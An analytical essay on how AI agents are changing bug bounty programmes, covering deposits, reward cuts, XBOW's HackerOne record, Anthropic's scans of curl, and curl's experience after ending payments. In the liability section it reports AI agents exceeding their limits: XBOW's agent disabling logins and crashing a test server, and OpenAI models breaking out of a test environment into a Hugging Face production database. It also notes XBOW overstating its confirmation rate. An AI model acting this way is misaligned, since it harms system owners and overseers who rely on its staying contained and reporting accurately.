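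Sherlock asks for a larger deposit, which *Web3 Bug Bounty Programs Explained* puts at $250 per submission. In a pitch to one potential customer, Sherlock said the money pays its auditors to check the report. This is a neat way to make submitters pay for triage, but even $250 does little to deter weak reports when the reward is very large. Sherlock advertises a minimum of $100,000 for a critical flaw in Aave, a lending service. If the usual deposit applies there, the result of a $2 agent run is worth submitting at a 0.25% chance of success, about the same as for a $1,000 reward with no deposit. A deposit would have to grow with the severity that the reporter claims. Cantina's penalty for exaggeration is a step towards that.

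The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency, charges reporters a fee by making them "burn", or destroy, a small amount of the currency before they can submit anything. Its guide for AI agents explains the fee and the proof it expects from them. People with real findings lose the fee too, but they probably won't mind, since they can earn up to $1 million for a critical flaw. Burning the fee also addresses Cohen's main worry about his own proposal, that swindlers could set up bounties for fake projects and keep the deposits. Since nobody receives the burned money, nobody has a reason to reject good reports in order to collect more of it.

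Sherlock says its deposits discourage spam, but it sells the service and gives no figures. Decred, a small cryptocurrency with a top reward of $30,000, has published a fuller account. Decred's *Program Delays* (2026) says that reports had increased tenfold in a year by April 2026, and that developers were seven to ten days behind but still thought the valid reports were worth the trouble. Five weeks later, Decred suspended the bounty until its developers could find some protection against spam. *Bounty Program Hiatus* (2026) says reports were getting longer and worse. The bounty reopened on 14 July with a $5 deposit, which *Bounty Program Resumes* (2026) says reporters may get back even for a rejected report if they acted in good faith.

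On 12 August, four weeks after the reopening, someone reported a critical flaw that allowed the same coins to be spent twice. The developers confirmed it and had a fix nearly ready when somebody used the flaw to create about 2,078 coins on 16 and 17 August (Decred, 2026). So the deposit did not keep out the report that mattered most. Decred's account of the incident gives no figures on how much slop the deposit kept out. By the formula, $5 should hardly matter, since it raises the agent's threshold on a $1,000 reward from 0.2% to 0.7%. The deposit could still reduce slop because someone has to set up a wallet, buy the right currency and approve a payment, and many people who let an agent send reports for them may not bother.

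Deposits are hardest on researchers with little money, and $250 is a lot to risk in a poor country. Even a careful researcher who finds a real flaw can easily report it after someone else has. Whether they then lose the deposit depends on the platform. Under its *Platform Rules*, Sherlock does not refund the deposit if the bug was already public or appeared in an earlier audit.

A commenter under Cohen's post points to a rule that needs no cash. Sherlock pays researchers in its code-review contests only if they have at least two valid findings and more than 20% of their submissions are valid. An operator with 250 reports and a 1% success rate would earn nothing, but unfortunately so would a beginner with one excellent finding.

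### Changing the price afterwards

HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty shows how badly new terms can be received. The program stopped taking reports in March 2026. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, reports that it then cut its rewards by between 76% and 89% in May. The reward for a critical flaw fell from $9,250 to $2,257, and for a medium one from $1,843 to $297. Since the program was already closed to new reports, the cuts couldn't keep out low-quality ones and instead reduced pay for people who had already done the work. One researcher who had waited months for payment on a medium flaw received $297.

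HackerOne told Lyons that rewards in this pool adjust automatically to what its sponsors contribute, and that the programme's description says so. It didn't answer directly when she asked whether AI-generated reports had played a part. Jakub Ciolek, who had expected about $8,500 for two flaws and was still waiting, objected less to the amount than to the timing. He thinks serious researchers will factor in the risk of such changes or stop taking part.

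The entry threshold can account for his point. Suppose a researcher sees a one-in-four chance that a promised $1,843 will turn into $297. The reward is worth about $1,457 on average, so the threshold for someone who puts in $500 of time rises from 27% to 34%. The $2 agent's threshold stays below 0.2%. Like a price cut, unpredictable payment mostly discourages the people sponsors want to keep. Ciolek no longer actively looks for bounties, though he will still report serious flaws he comes across.

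Sponsors can easily avoid this. GitHub pays the old rates for every report filed before 27 July, including those still in its queue. ZCG, the committee that funds work on the Zcash cryptocurrency, honoured its old terms even when it closed its bounty, which it had come to see as a "disclosure lottery". OpenAI applied its higher prices to reports it hadn't yet paid for, and made up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. Being generous about past reports is cheaper when prices are going up, but a sponsor that cuts prices owes the old price only on a backlog of known size.

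Ciolek also thinks bounties pay for the wrong thing, because plausible bugs are now easy to find and the hard part is confirming that a flaw matters and getting it fixed. The Internet Bug Bounty had spent 80% of its money on discoveries and 20% on fixes, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Google has started to reward Android reports that come with a proposed fix. An agent can write a bad fix as easily as a bad report, so a sponsor would have to pay only for fixes it adopts.

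### What HackerOne's payouts show

HackerOne's best evidence for its position is that payments to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and faster still in the third quarter. Sponsors as a group clearly haven't stopped buying, despite the closures at curl and elsewhere. But the total could have risen because more sponsors joined, researchers found more flaws, or each flaw earned more, and the 26% figure doesn't separate these causes. It also leaves out the hours sponsors spent on reports they rejected, which is why curl quit. Dataconomy puts HackerOne's count of valid reports for 2025 at 85,000, up 7%, which also excludes rejected reports.

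The new terms also came too late to have caused much of the rise. Apple brought in its cap in June, GitHub changed its prices in late July, and OpenAI raised its rewards in November. A sponsor that kept paying the old prices for more and more easy flaws would also have added to the 26%, and GitHub and Google are trying to escape that situation.

GitHub, Apple and OpenAI explained the purpose of their new rules but announced them without before-and-after figures on slop, and OpenAI's rules are only a month old. The clearest results so far are the failures at Nextcloud and Google's open-source bounty, where stricter rules didn't prevent a later halt. Nextcloud relied on screenshots, which an agent can fake, and on reputation points, which don't deter a new account because it has none to lose. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how well a captured flag or a $50 deposit would have worked.

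## The case for inviting agents in, or running them oneself

Deposits, caps and lower prices are all meant to restrain the people who operate agents. Other people see agents' cheap searches as useful labour. Some want platforms to accept agents as ordinary participants, with accounts and tasks that suit them. Others would stop inviting the public to take part, because a software maker that wants a model to search its code can run the model itself.

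### XBOW's climb up the HackerOne ranking

XBOW, a security startup, sells an automated tester that attacks websites the way an intruder would. In June 2025 it ranked first in the US on HackerOne. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, according to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*. Of the reports from the last 90 days covered, sponsors rated 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so a third were high or critical.

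XBOW's own counts contradict its further claim that sponsors confirmed every submission. Sponsors had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303, mostly in disclosure programmes that didn't fix them. They had closed 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as "informative", which roughly means true but not worth acting on. Another 36 didn't apply, and XBOW withdrew most of those. Excluding the 158 reports still awaiting a decision, sponsors accepted 433 of 886, or 49%. HackerOne reported the same success rate for autonomous agents in 2025, so XBOW may account for much of that figure.

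Even so, 49% is far better than the 5% at curl that summer. The main reason seems to be that XBOW checked its findings before sending them. It built a separate check, which it calls a validator, for each kind of flaw. For cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets code to run in other visitors' browsers, the validator opens the site in a real browser and checks whether the planted code ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works on the tool, prefers fixed tests like this to a second model's opinion. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes him on the "good reasons not to trust language models" that report a vulnerability.

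People chose the targets for XBOW's tester, sometimes supplied login details, and helped turn each sponsor's rules into something the software could follow, though XBOW describes the tester as needing no human input. People also read every report before it went out, because HackerOne required it. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, founder Oege de Moor adds that engineers adjusted the system when a task took more than 100 attempts.

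Critics thought the ranking rewarded quantity. Michiel Prins of HackerOne told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. A forum post, *Milestone announcements by young AI applications startups*, puts XBOW's total bounties at under $40,000 since February 2024 and cites a colleague's estimate that 90% of its score came from cross-site scripting, one of the easiest flaws to find automatically. De Moor conceded that XBOW earned less from the bounties than it spent on computing. XBOW could afford the loss because it also gained publicity and records of its runs that it could use to improve its models.

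HackerOne kept XBOW on the platform but changed the leaderboard. According to HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, the leaderboard now ranks individual researchers separately from AI-powered collectives. That seems fair to the individuals, who were competing with a venture-funded company with several staff.

After XBOW reached first place worldwide for the second quarter of 2025, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the company would shift its focus from the contest to testing customers' software before release. The company raised $120 million in March 2026 at a valuation above $1 billion, according to XBOW (2026).

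Agents can now find more than easy flaws. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported that Google had paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward for a Chrome attack. XBOW had combined three previously unknown bugs so that loading a web page was enough to let an attacker run code on a Windows computer. Dolan-Gavitt built the attack in six days with agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for about $40,000 in AI charges. He estimates that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months. But the six days followed months of practice, and XBOW's first attack of this kind took two months.

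People still played a large part. The agents searched the source code, tested ideas and drafted the exploit, while the researchers picked targets, challenged results and decided which bugs to combine. When Google already knew about one of the bugs, the researchers replaced it with a spare. Google had raised its top rewards partly to get what automated tools couldn't find, and in this case it paid for work that people and agents had done together.

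### Accounts and tasks made for agents

XBOW's experience suggests that an agent-friendly bounty would need rules that software can read. Its software had trouble with the rules that sponsors write for people, and one programme removed it because the rules barred automatic scanners. Many of the reports that sponsors closed as informative fell under exclusions specific to a programme, such as a refusal to accept flaws in third-party software. A sponsor could publish its exclusions, the permitted addresses and a limit on requests per minute in a machine-readable form. It could also supply a copy of the product with test accounts and invented customer data. The Ethereum Foundation's guide for agents is an early step towards this.

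Sponsors get the benefit of the search without paying for the attempts that fail. Suppose ten operators each spend $5,000 on a search and only one finds a flaw, for which the sponsor pays $10,000. The sponsor gets $50,000 worth of searching for $10,000. Together the operators lose $40,000, so they will keep taking part only if they also want something else, as XBOW did, or expect better luck.

An interface for agents would also make submission easier for careless operators. An account name doesn't show whether the operator's validators are as good as XBOW's. Agent accounts would therefore still need some of the terms that GitHub and Apple apply to people, and above all proof that software can check, such as a captured flag. Admitting agents is easier for contest organisers, at least where software scores the entries.

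### What direct scanning delivered at curl

The other proposal is for organizations to run the agents themselves instead of relying on outsiders. In March 2026 the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, predicted that much high-impact research would soon consist of "pointing an agent at a source tree and typing 'find me zero days'". Zero days are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

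Curl's maintainers tried something close to this in November, when they enrolled in OSS-Scanner. Anthropic runs the service on its own machines and searches important open-source projects for flaws. Its first email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had yet to examine when Stenberg published *curl on OSS-Scanner*. These were the verdicts on the 45:

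| Curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong | 1 |

The wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports pointed to a real defect, so they were far from slop. Stenberg rates them as high in quality but says far too many called an ordinary bug a vulnerability. Only 11% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, which was below curl's average for 2026, although the maintainers had also recently raised their standard for low-severity flaws. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the findings, compared with about 43% of the reports curl received earlier in the year. Many were problems that no user had ever run into.

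The maintainers had plenty of work to do afterwards, and Stenberg filed the reports over several days to avoid overloading them. He found the reports too long. Some of the proposed patches were almost right, but more often people had to write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote, and he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. If each report took as long to check as curl's reports did in 2025, the team spent between 14 and 108 hours per confirmed flaw. The scripts for reproducing each problem probably reduced that time.

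A human expert with an AI partner did no better by this measure. In June 2026 an engineer from Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reports a list of 22 issues, of which curl had confirmed one (about 5%) as a vulnerability. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false alarms. The comparison with OSS-Scanner is loose because Trail of Bits listed issues "with various degrees of severity", whereas OSS-Scanner presented all 45 of its issues as vulnerabilities. Curl may also have confirmed more of the 22 later.

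Anthropic's Mythos, a restricted-access model, had scanned curl a month earlier. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says the scan covered 178,000 lines of code and found one confirmed flaw. The next release of curl fixed 18 flaws, one of them dating from March 2001. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes these to a community effort that followed the Mythos finding. A maintainer who had relied on Mythos alone would have missed nearly all of them.

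Curl's 2026 count is also a reason to keep accepting reports from outsiders. Mythos, Trail of Bits and OSS-Scanner together supplied seven confirmed flaws. Curl had confirmed 81 that year when Stenberg wrote about OSS-Scanner, so at least 74 came from somewhere else. Some of those may have come from the four AI tools that curl's maintainers run themselves, but Stenberg gives no breakdown. The outsiders who reported the others probably used AI too, but they searched in ways that the big scans hadn't.

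Open calls miss flaws as well. OSS-Scanner found five flaws in a project that outsiders had been searching heavily all year. Firefox has paid outsiders to find flaws for many years, yet The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that AI helped find 81 that nobody had known about. It makes sense for a sponsor to scan its own code first and offer rewards for what remains. It would also avoid paying outsiders for flaws that a scan can find for a few dollars.

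A sponsor that runs the scanning agent itself also has a strong reason to filter out bad findings before an engineer sees them, because it pays for both the search and the checking. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which auditor agents propose flaws and a second group of agents argues for and against each one. The system then merges duplicates and, where possible, runs an input that triggers the bug. Curl's arrangement with Anthropic lacks this incentive, because Anthropic pays for the search while curl's maintainers do most of the checking.

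### Do different searches find the same flaws?

Kara Sprague of HackerOne argues in an interview with Zorz that adding more models doesn't bring the variety of a crowd, because models trained on similar data and aimed at the same target may all look in the same places. How much this matters depends on how much their findings overlap. Suppose two models each find 30% of the flaws in a program. If their results are independent, together they find 51%, since the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. If the second model finds only the flaws the first found, the total stays at 30%.

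*DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026), a test by the hosting company Vercel, gave each model 50 starting files from a codebase with 231 known flaws. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 71 of them (30.7%), and 20 of the 25 runs found fewer than a fifth. About 96% of what GPT-5.6 Sol reported was real, so the main problem with the best scans is now the flaws they miss.

Different models seem to miss different flaws. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl ran four models on a financial app and a voting app and sorted their findings into 53 categories. Only two categories appeared in all four models' results. That exaggerates the differences somewhat, because one model wasn't run on the voting app and some of the findings may be false. But every model, including two small ones running on a laptop, found real flaws that the others missed. One small model also found noticeably different flaws depending on which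 of two Claude models wrote its prompts.

A sponsor can get some variety from a single model by running it more than once. Aikido, which sells automated testing, ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed flaws, and pooling the three runs improved coverage for most of the models. PentesterLab (2026) summarises this test and an Anthropic experiment with 45 agents on 15 open-source projects. In the Anthropic experiment, agents that shared a forum found surprisingly few of the same flaws as agents that worked separately. But the agents also agreed with each other too readily and could repeat one mistake many times. Traders' agents that share a model have a similar weakness, which matters more in a market because the price is supposed to combine separate opinions.

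XBOW's 2025 data, reported in *Agents Built From Alloys*, support Sprague more directly. XBOW built an agent that switched at random between two models as it worked on a hacking puzzle. Two runs of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 solved 57.5% of the puzzles between them, and one run of Sonnet plus one of Google's Gemini 2.5 solved 57.2%, so running the two models separately gained nothing. Two runs of the mixed agent solved 68.8%. An agent that mixed two Anthropic models did only as well as the average of the two. These models are now old, but the result suggests that a sponsor should care more about who trained its models than about how many it uses.

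Sprague's other argument is that a model reading the code may miss flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse, because the code does what it was written to do. In HackerOne's survey, 72% of researchers named such flaws as their fastest-growing category. A SecurityWeek article on XBOW's test of Mythos makes a related point, quoting the security expert Gary McGraw: "You can't find design defects by staring at code".

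Nohl's voting app is a counterexample to this, or at least a warning against relying on it too heavily. One of the set-ups reported that a voter could cast negative votes at no cost and that someone could stuff ballots without logging in. Recognising either flaw requires knowing what an election is for. The models had a long review guide to follow and an app with an obvious purpose, so they may do worse on an insurer's claims process that nobody has written down. But an employee who knows that process could explain it to an agent. That would weaken the case for paying strangers, who usually know less about the business than its staff.

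### Who pays for the computing

Ubl and Dodds estimate that a full scan of a large codebase costs about $1,200 with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and over $5,000 with the top OpenAI model. Commercial tests start at a similar price. *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, by Carettoni and Trummer, reports that XBOW and Aikido each charged $4,000 for a standard test in spring 2026. A bank could easily afford this. But Curl's gold sponsors give $1,000 a month, so a volunteer project that had to repeat a scan after every release would soon run short of money.

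Almost no one can afford the largest searches. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, puts the cost of a single OpenAI run at $1.2 million. The run produced 948 ways to take full control of a Linux computer and a patch for every flaw involved. Each exploit cost about $1,270, not far above the average HackerOne bounty of $970, but whoever commissions a scan has to pay even if it finds nothing.

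AI laboratories have so far paid for much of the scanning of free software, which helps projects that could never afford it, but the laboratories also decide which projects to scan and when to stop. The bounty platforms are adapting too. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) reports that Bugcrowd began selling its own continuous agent-run testing in July 2026, so its customers can now buy both crowd testing and a partial substitute for it from the same company.

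### Who is liable when an agent does damage

An agent can delete data while it looks for a way into a system. In a comparison sponsored by Aikido, Carettoni and Trummer ran XBOW's agent against a copy of Fider, a program for collecting customer feedback. The agent switched off a login method and later deleted its own test account. The server stopped responding twice, and Fider sent over 4,800 emails. Nobody was harmed because the copy was set up for the test, but on a live site the same actions could have locked out customers.

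An agent can't pay damages or sign a contract. A company harmed by an agent has to pursue the account holder, the firm that sold the agent or possibly the laboratory that trained the model, and each can blame the others. Bounty rules usually promise not to sue researchers who follow them. If an agent breaks the rules, its operator may lose that protection without knowing it. Ubl and Dodds describe a case in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached a production database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though no person had told them to.

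HackerOne's requirement that a person review automated reports helps with false claims, but the review comes too late to prevent damage an agent does while searching for bugs. Platforms that want to invite agents should probably require a named operator who accepts responsibility for everything the agent does, and perhaps insurance for tests on live systems. These requirements would be hard on pseudonymous researchers. Sponsors could spare them the requirements by providing a copy of the system to attack, where an agent can do little harm.

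Direct scanning makes this simpler, because the sponsor gives permission and can settle liability in a contract before the test begins. The sponsor can also run the agent on source code or a private copy. Liability for bad advice is less clear. If a curl maintainer had accepted OSS-Scanner's backwards fix, users would have suffered from a flawed change that Anthropic's service proposed and a volunteer approved. Open-source licences generally disclaim responsibility for defects, so those users would probably have had no one to sue.

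### Dependence on a few laboratories

If sponsors replaced the crowd with direct scans, they might end up buying from a handful of companies. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest security models, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. That is more than all the valid reports HackerOne counted in a year. The totals aren't strictly comparable, since sponsors have usually judged that the flaw in a valid bounty report matters.

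Access is also a concern for independent researchers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three levels of permission. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 security tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for people without permission, 46 for those at the lowest level and none for those at the next level up. A capable outsider whom Anthropic doesn't approve therefore competes with a much weaker tool. A laboratory that both sells scans and sets these levels also decides how strong its competitors can be.

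No model has kept its lead for long, however. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, from April 2026, found that other models missed flaws that Mythos had found unless the testers gave them revealing hints. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that by May the UK's AI Security Institute had judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. A company can also run a downloadable model on its own machines, without showing its code to anyone. In Vercel's test, one such model, Kimi K3, scored half as much as the leader for about a fifth of the cost.

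## Does the reward cause the flood? The record of one project

Curl is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of ending a bounty. The project paid for reports of security flaws for almost seven years, stopped on a known date and then kept accepting reports without paying for them. Stenberg publishes figures most weeks and makes both rejected and real reports public. But curl is only one project, and several other things changed in the same few months.

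### Seven years of rewards

Curl's bounty began on HackerOne in April 2019. For many years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a pool that also paid for flaws in Node.js. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*, from before the bounty closed, lists 477 reports, about six a month, of which 73 (15.4%) were real vulnerabilities. A low-severity flaw earned roughly $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000, and the average was $1,220. Curl itself received 20% of the pool's money for each bounty, which gave the project a small financial reason to keep going. By the time it closed, the bounty had produced 87 confirmed flaws and paid out just over $100,000.

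In 2025 reports arrived at more than twice the earlier rate, and the share confirmed fell from above 15% to below 5%. Sending a weak report still made financial sense, because a 5% chance of an average reward was worth about $61, far more than a $2 agent run. Stenberg also wondered whether the bounty's first five years had used up the flaws that were easy to find. That looks unlikely now, given how many flaws people found in 2026, though better tools may have made hard flaws easy to find.

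Stenberg (2025) proposed in *A future off HackerOne?* to deal with the problem in steps. Curl would first move its reports to GitHub and see whether banning people worked better there. If that didn't help enough, it would drop the reward, although he suspected that this "won't change things much". After that, it might ask reporters for a contract or a deposit. He took the first two steps together on 31 January 2026, so we can't tell from curl's figures which had an effect.

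Good AI-assisted reports were already reaching curl before it stopped paying bounties. Stenberg's weekly emails of 13, 20 and 27 December 2025 mention six, twelve and nine new reports, of which curl had confirmed two. Several were slop. But AI-powered tools had also found all three flaws awaiting publication on 13 December, and by the end of the month Stenberg thought that reporters almost always used AI.

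### What arrived without a reward

Reports declined in February 2026. In his weekly email of 12 February, Stenberg was unsure whether the drop would last. The new GitHub inbox had already received slop, as well as a report of a real flaw that had been in the code for over two decades. Later that month he wrote that the flow had "dried out substantially", but he suspected that some people just hadn't found the new address yet.

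GitHub was a poor place for confidential reports. It emailed the full text of each one to the team, with no way to turn the emails off, and curl couldn't publish the reports it rejected. Curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying rewards, and the flow of reports soon recovered.

| Period | Terms | New reports | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Paid, HackerOne | 6 to 9 a month | Above 15% |
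| 2025 | Paid, HackerOne | More than twice as many | Below 5% |
| Three weeks in December 2025 | Paid, HackerOne | 27, or one every 19 hours | 2 of 27 |
| February 2026 | Unpaid, GitHub | Far fewer | Not given |
| April 2026 | Unpaid, HackerOne | One every 20 hours | 15–16% |
| July 2026 | Closed | None accepted | None |
| First week of August 2026 | Unpaid, HackerOne | 7 | 1 of 7 |

*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) said in April that slop was no longer a problem and that reports were arriving at about twice the average rate for 2025. But by December 2025 curl was already getting a report every 19 hours, slightly more often than the one every 20 hours in Stenberg's weekly email of 18 April 2026. Three weeks is a short period to judge by, but the volume seems to have fallen for a month and then returned to its earlier level, and the big change was in the quality of the reports.

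The number of reports then kept rising. On one day in May 2026, curl received 18 reports, as many as it had received over two months in 2024, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May. By late May it was averaging more than one report a day.

Even without slop, many reports were wrong. About 15% described vulnerabilities, and earlier figures put ordinary bugs at about 43%, so roughly four in ten described neither. Some of these were duplicates, and others concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, sometimes badly. Someone still has to read such reports, though honest mistakes are less infuriating than invented flaws.

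### A month without reports

In June the maintainers decided that curl would not accept or handle any vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it.

Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers went back to features and documentation they had been neglecting, and some travelled. Curl had promised to keep supporting its paying customers during the break, so a worried company could have bought a support contract, but none did. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried, though many may not have noticed the break.

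Stenberg expected an avalanche of reports when the form reopened. The first came within 30 minutes, but in his weekly email of 8 August 2026 he counted only seven that week, one of which identified a real flaw of low severity. At the rate of late May, people would have sent more than 30 reports during the closure, so most of them evidently hadn't saved their findings for August. They may have moved on to other projects, as other security teams that Stenberg belongs to saw little slowdown in July. Or the record June release may have fixed most of what the current tools could find in curl.

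If so, the relief did not last. Curl fixed nine flaws in its September release, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 more for 14 October. One was curl's first high-severity flaw in three years. Under rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the flaw in September. Curl's old bounty would have paid almost $5,000 for it.

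By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as in the whole life of the bounty. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 81 include flaws from January, when curl still paid, and probably some that the maintainers found with their own tools. Most of the 81 were minor, but paying even the old low-severity reward of $500 for each would have cost about $40,000.

### Did the money make the difference?

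When Stenberg closed the bounty, HackerOne gave him figures for comparable open-source projects. Over the previous four quarters, reports to curl had risen sharply, while reports to other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. Node.js and Rails drew on the same pool of money as curl. If a reward were enough to cause a flood, those projects should have had one too. Stenberg still suspected money was a big part of the explanation, but he admitted he didn't know why curl suffered more than the others. The reward may have had a larger effect at curl because the project is famous, and almost anyone who asks a chatbot for a program to attack will have heard of it.

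The other projects soon had the same problem. Node.js received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), which was close to curl's rate at the time. Node.js responded by requiring reporters to have a good record, and in February it stopped taking HackerOne reports from newcomers altogether. Rails also received slop. Tenderlove Making (2026), a blog by a member of the Rails team, describes a report whose sender had forgotten to delete the AI's closing notes. The notes included a statement that the report was ready to submit and an expected bounty of $1,040 to $1,600, so this reporter, at least, was clearly motivated by money.

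So rewards do attract some slop, but a project can be flooded without offering any. Curl's own record from March onwards shows this, and the volume elsewhere suggests that the end of payment made little difference to the total. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) puts the rise in reports across the industry at 100% or more after the release of stronger models in February. A rough way to separate the effect of payment from the effect of better models is to divide curl's growth by everyone else's:

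effect of ending payment = (curl's reports after ÷ before) / (other programmes' reports after ÷ before) ≈ 2/2 = 1.

A result of 1 means that ending payment had no effect, while 0.5 would mean that it had halved the number of reports. The estimate is crude. HackerOne gives only a minimum for the industry, and if reports elsewhere had tripled, the result would be 0.67. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in showing that bounties aren't to blame, and its figure covers companies that have little in common with curl.

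The improvement in quality is harder to explain. When someone asked on social media what curl had changed in March, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He had also run a quick poll, which he called unscientific, in which people from 27 other projects reported the same trend. The projects included Ruby, whose reports had been flat in 2025, and Firefox, which pays people who report flaws. If Firefox's reports improved while it was paying for them, curl's probably would have improved while it was paying for them too.

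However, better tools can't be the full explanation. Nextcloud, Decred and Google still got enough bad reports to halt bounties between April and October, even though their reporters could use the same improved models as curl's. This is the best evidence that money still attracts slop, but it comes from sponsors that had enough trouble to announce it, because programmes that pay and get good reports have less reason to write about it.

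The maintainers' own use of AI also complicates the comparison. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, says they have been using its scanner since early February. Outsiders could no longer report any flaw the maintainers fixed that way, which should have lowered the confirmed rate. The rate tripled anyway, so the scanner can't explain the recovery. The move to GitHub and back could explain the dip in February, but hardly the good quality of reports in April, when they were coming through HackerOne again.

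A reward is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause a flood of reports, and people will report real flaws in a famous project without being paid. Ending payment may have helped curl get rid of slop, but the record can't show that it did, and it provides very little evidence about obscure projects.

An experiment could settle whether the reward causes the flood. HackerOne could recruit, say, 40 open-source projects that pay for reports of flaws and choose 20 at random to stop paying on the same day. All 40 would keep the same submission form and entry rules for six months. People who didn't know which projects still paid would then judge how many reports were slop. The random choice matters because projects that decide for themselves to stop paying usually do so during an unusually bad spell, which tends to ease anyway.

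An easier test would use the several projects that lost their rewards when the Internet Bug Bounty paused in March, since they hadn't chosen to end them. One of these, Node.js, still takes reports through HackerOne, so its reporting channel didn't change. Its new entry rules came only weeks earlier, which makes it somewhat harder to isolate the effect of losing the reward, but other projects in the pool may not have changed theirs. HackerOne presumably has the monthly figures for all of them and could compare them with projects whose funding continued.

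### Why people report flaws for nothing

Many of the reporters curl doesn't pay are paid by someone else. Joshua Rogers, who said that the real incentive for finding a flaw in curl was fame, now looks for flaws in it for AISLE. In curl's published vulnerability list, six of the first seven entries for October name him as the finder, and the other names Anthropic.

AISLE advertises that it has found 17 published curl flaws, more than three times as many as any other AI security company. In August, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security were finding no more flaws and that only three were awaiting the next release. Fort says in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that his company found six more within days. His post is marketing, but the count is consistent with the September release, which fixed nine flaws.

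For such a company, beating two of the largest AI laboratories on famous software is worth far more than $500. A $300 search with a 15% chance of success breaks even if the company values the credit at $2,000, a small sum for advertising. The company had reason to search curl without any reward, so curl couldn't have deterred it by cutting the reward.

Individuals have less to sell, but they can still use the credit. Curl names the finder of each flaw, and Stenberg's guide suggests that reporters say how they want to be credited. A confirmed flaw also gets a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which a job applicant can list on a CV. Other people probably want practice. Most reports come from people who have never reported anything to curl before, which fits beginners trying out their tools on a well-known program, but also people who found a problem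 by accident and wanted to help. Many use pseudonyms, and Stenberg says he doesn't know their age, experience or employer, so nobody can say how common each motive is.

### Why curl can't ignore minor flaws

Curl's maintainers received so many reports of trivial problems that they considered dismissing everything of low severity, but they don't have the final say over CVE numbers. They have the right to assign numbers for flaws in curl's code. If they refuse, a reporter can appeal, and somebody else may then issue the number. Before they had that right, outsiders obtained two numbers for supposed curl flaws that Stenberg considers bogus, and he hasn't managed to get rid of them.

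*A CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first appeal since then. A reporter found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that began with a dot, such as ".example.com". The internet's naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so an attacker would practically need access to the victim's computer already. Curl fixed the bug in December 2025 but declined to give it a CVE number. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the catalogue, and the appeal reached curl on 10 February, ten days after the bounty closed. MITRE asked for curl's reasons again in May and June, got virtually the same answer each time, and agreed with curl on 24 June.

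Stenberg won, but he had to defend the same decision three times over more than four months. The case shows how much a number can matter to a reporter, though this one sent the report while curl still paid bounties and may also have hoped for one.

Giving in would have been easier for curl but would have made work for other people. About thirty billion installations contain curl's code, and security teams look for copies to update after each new number. Stenberg met with a large US power company whose scanner had flagged a curl file on a Windows computer. The company wanted him to upgrade it, but another program had installed the file, and only that program's maker could safely replace it.

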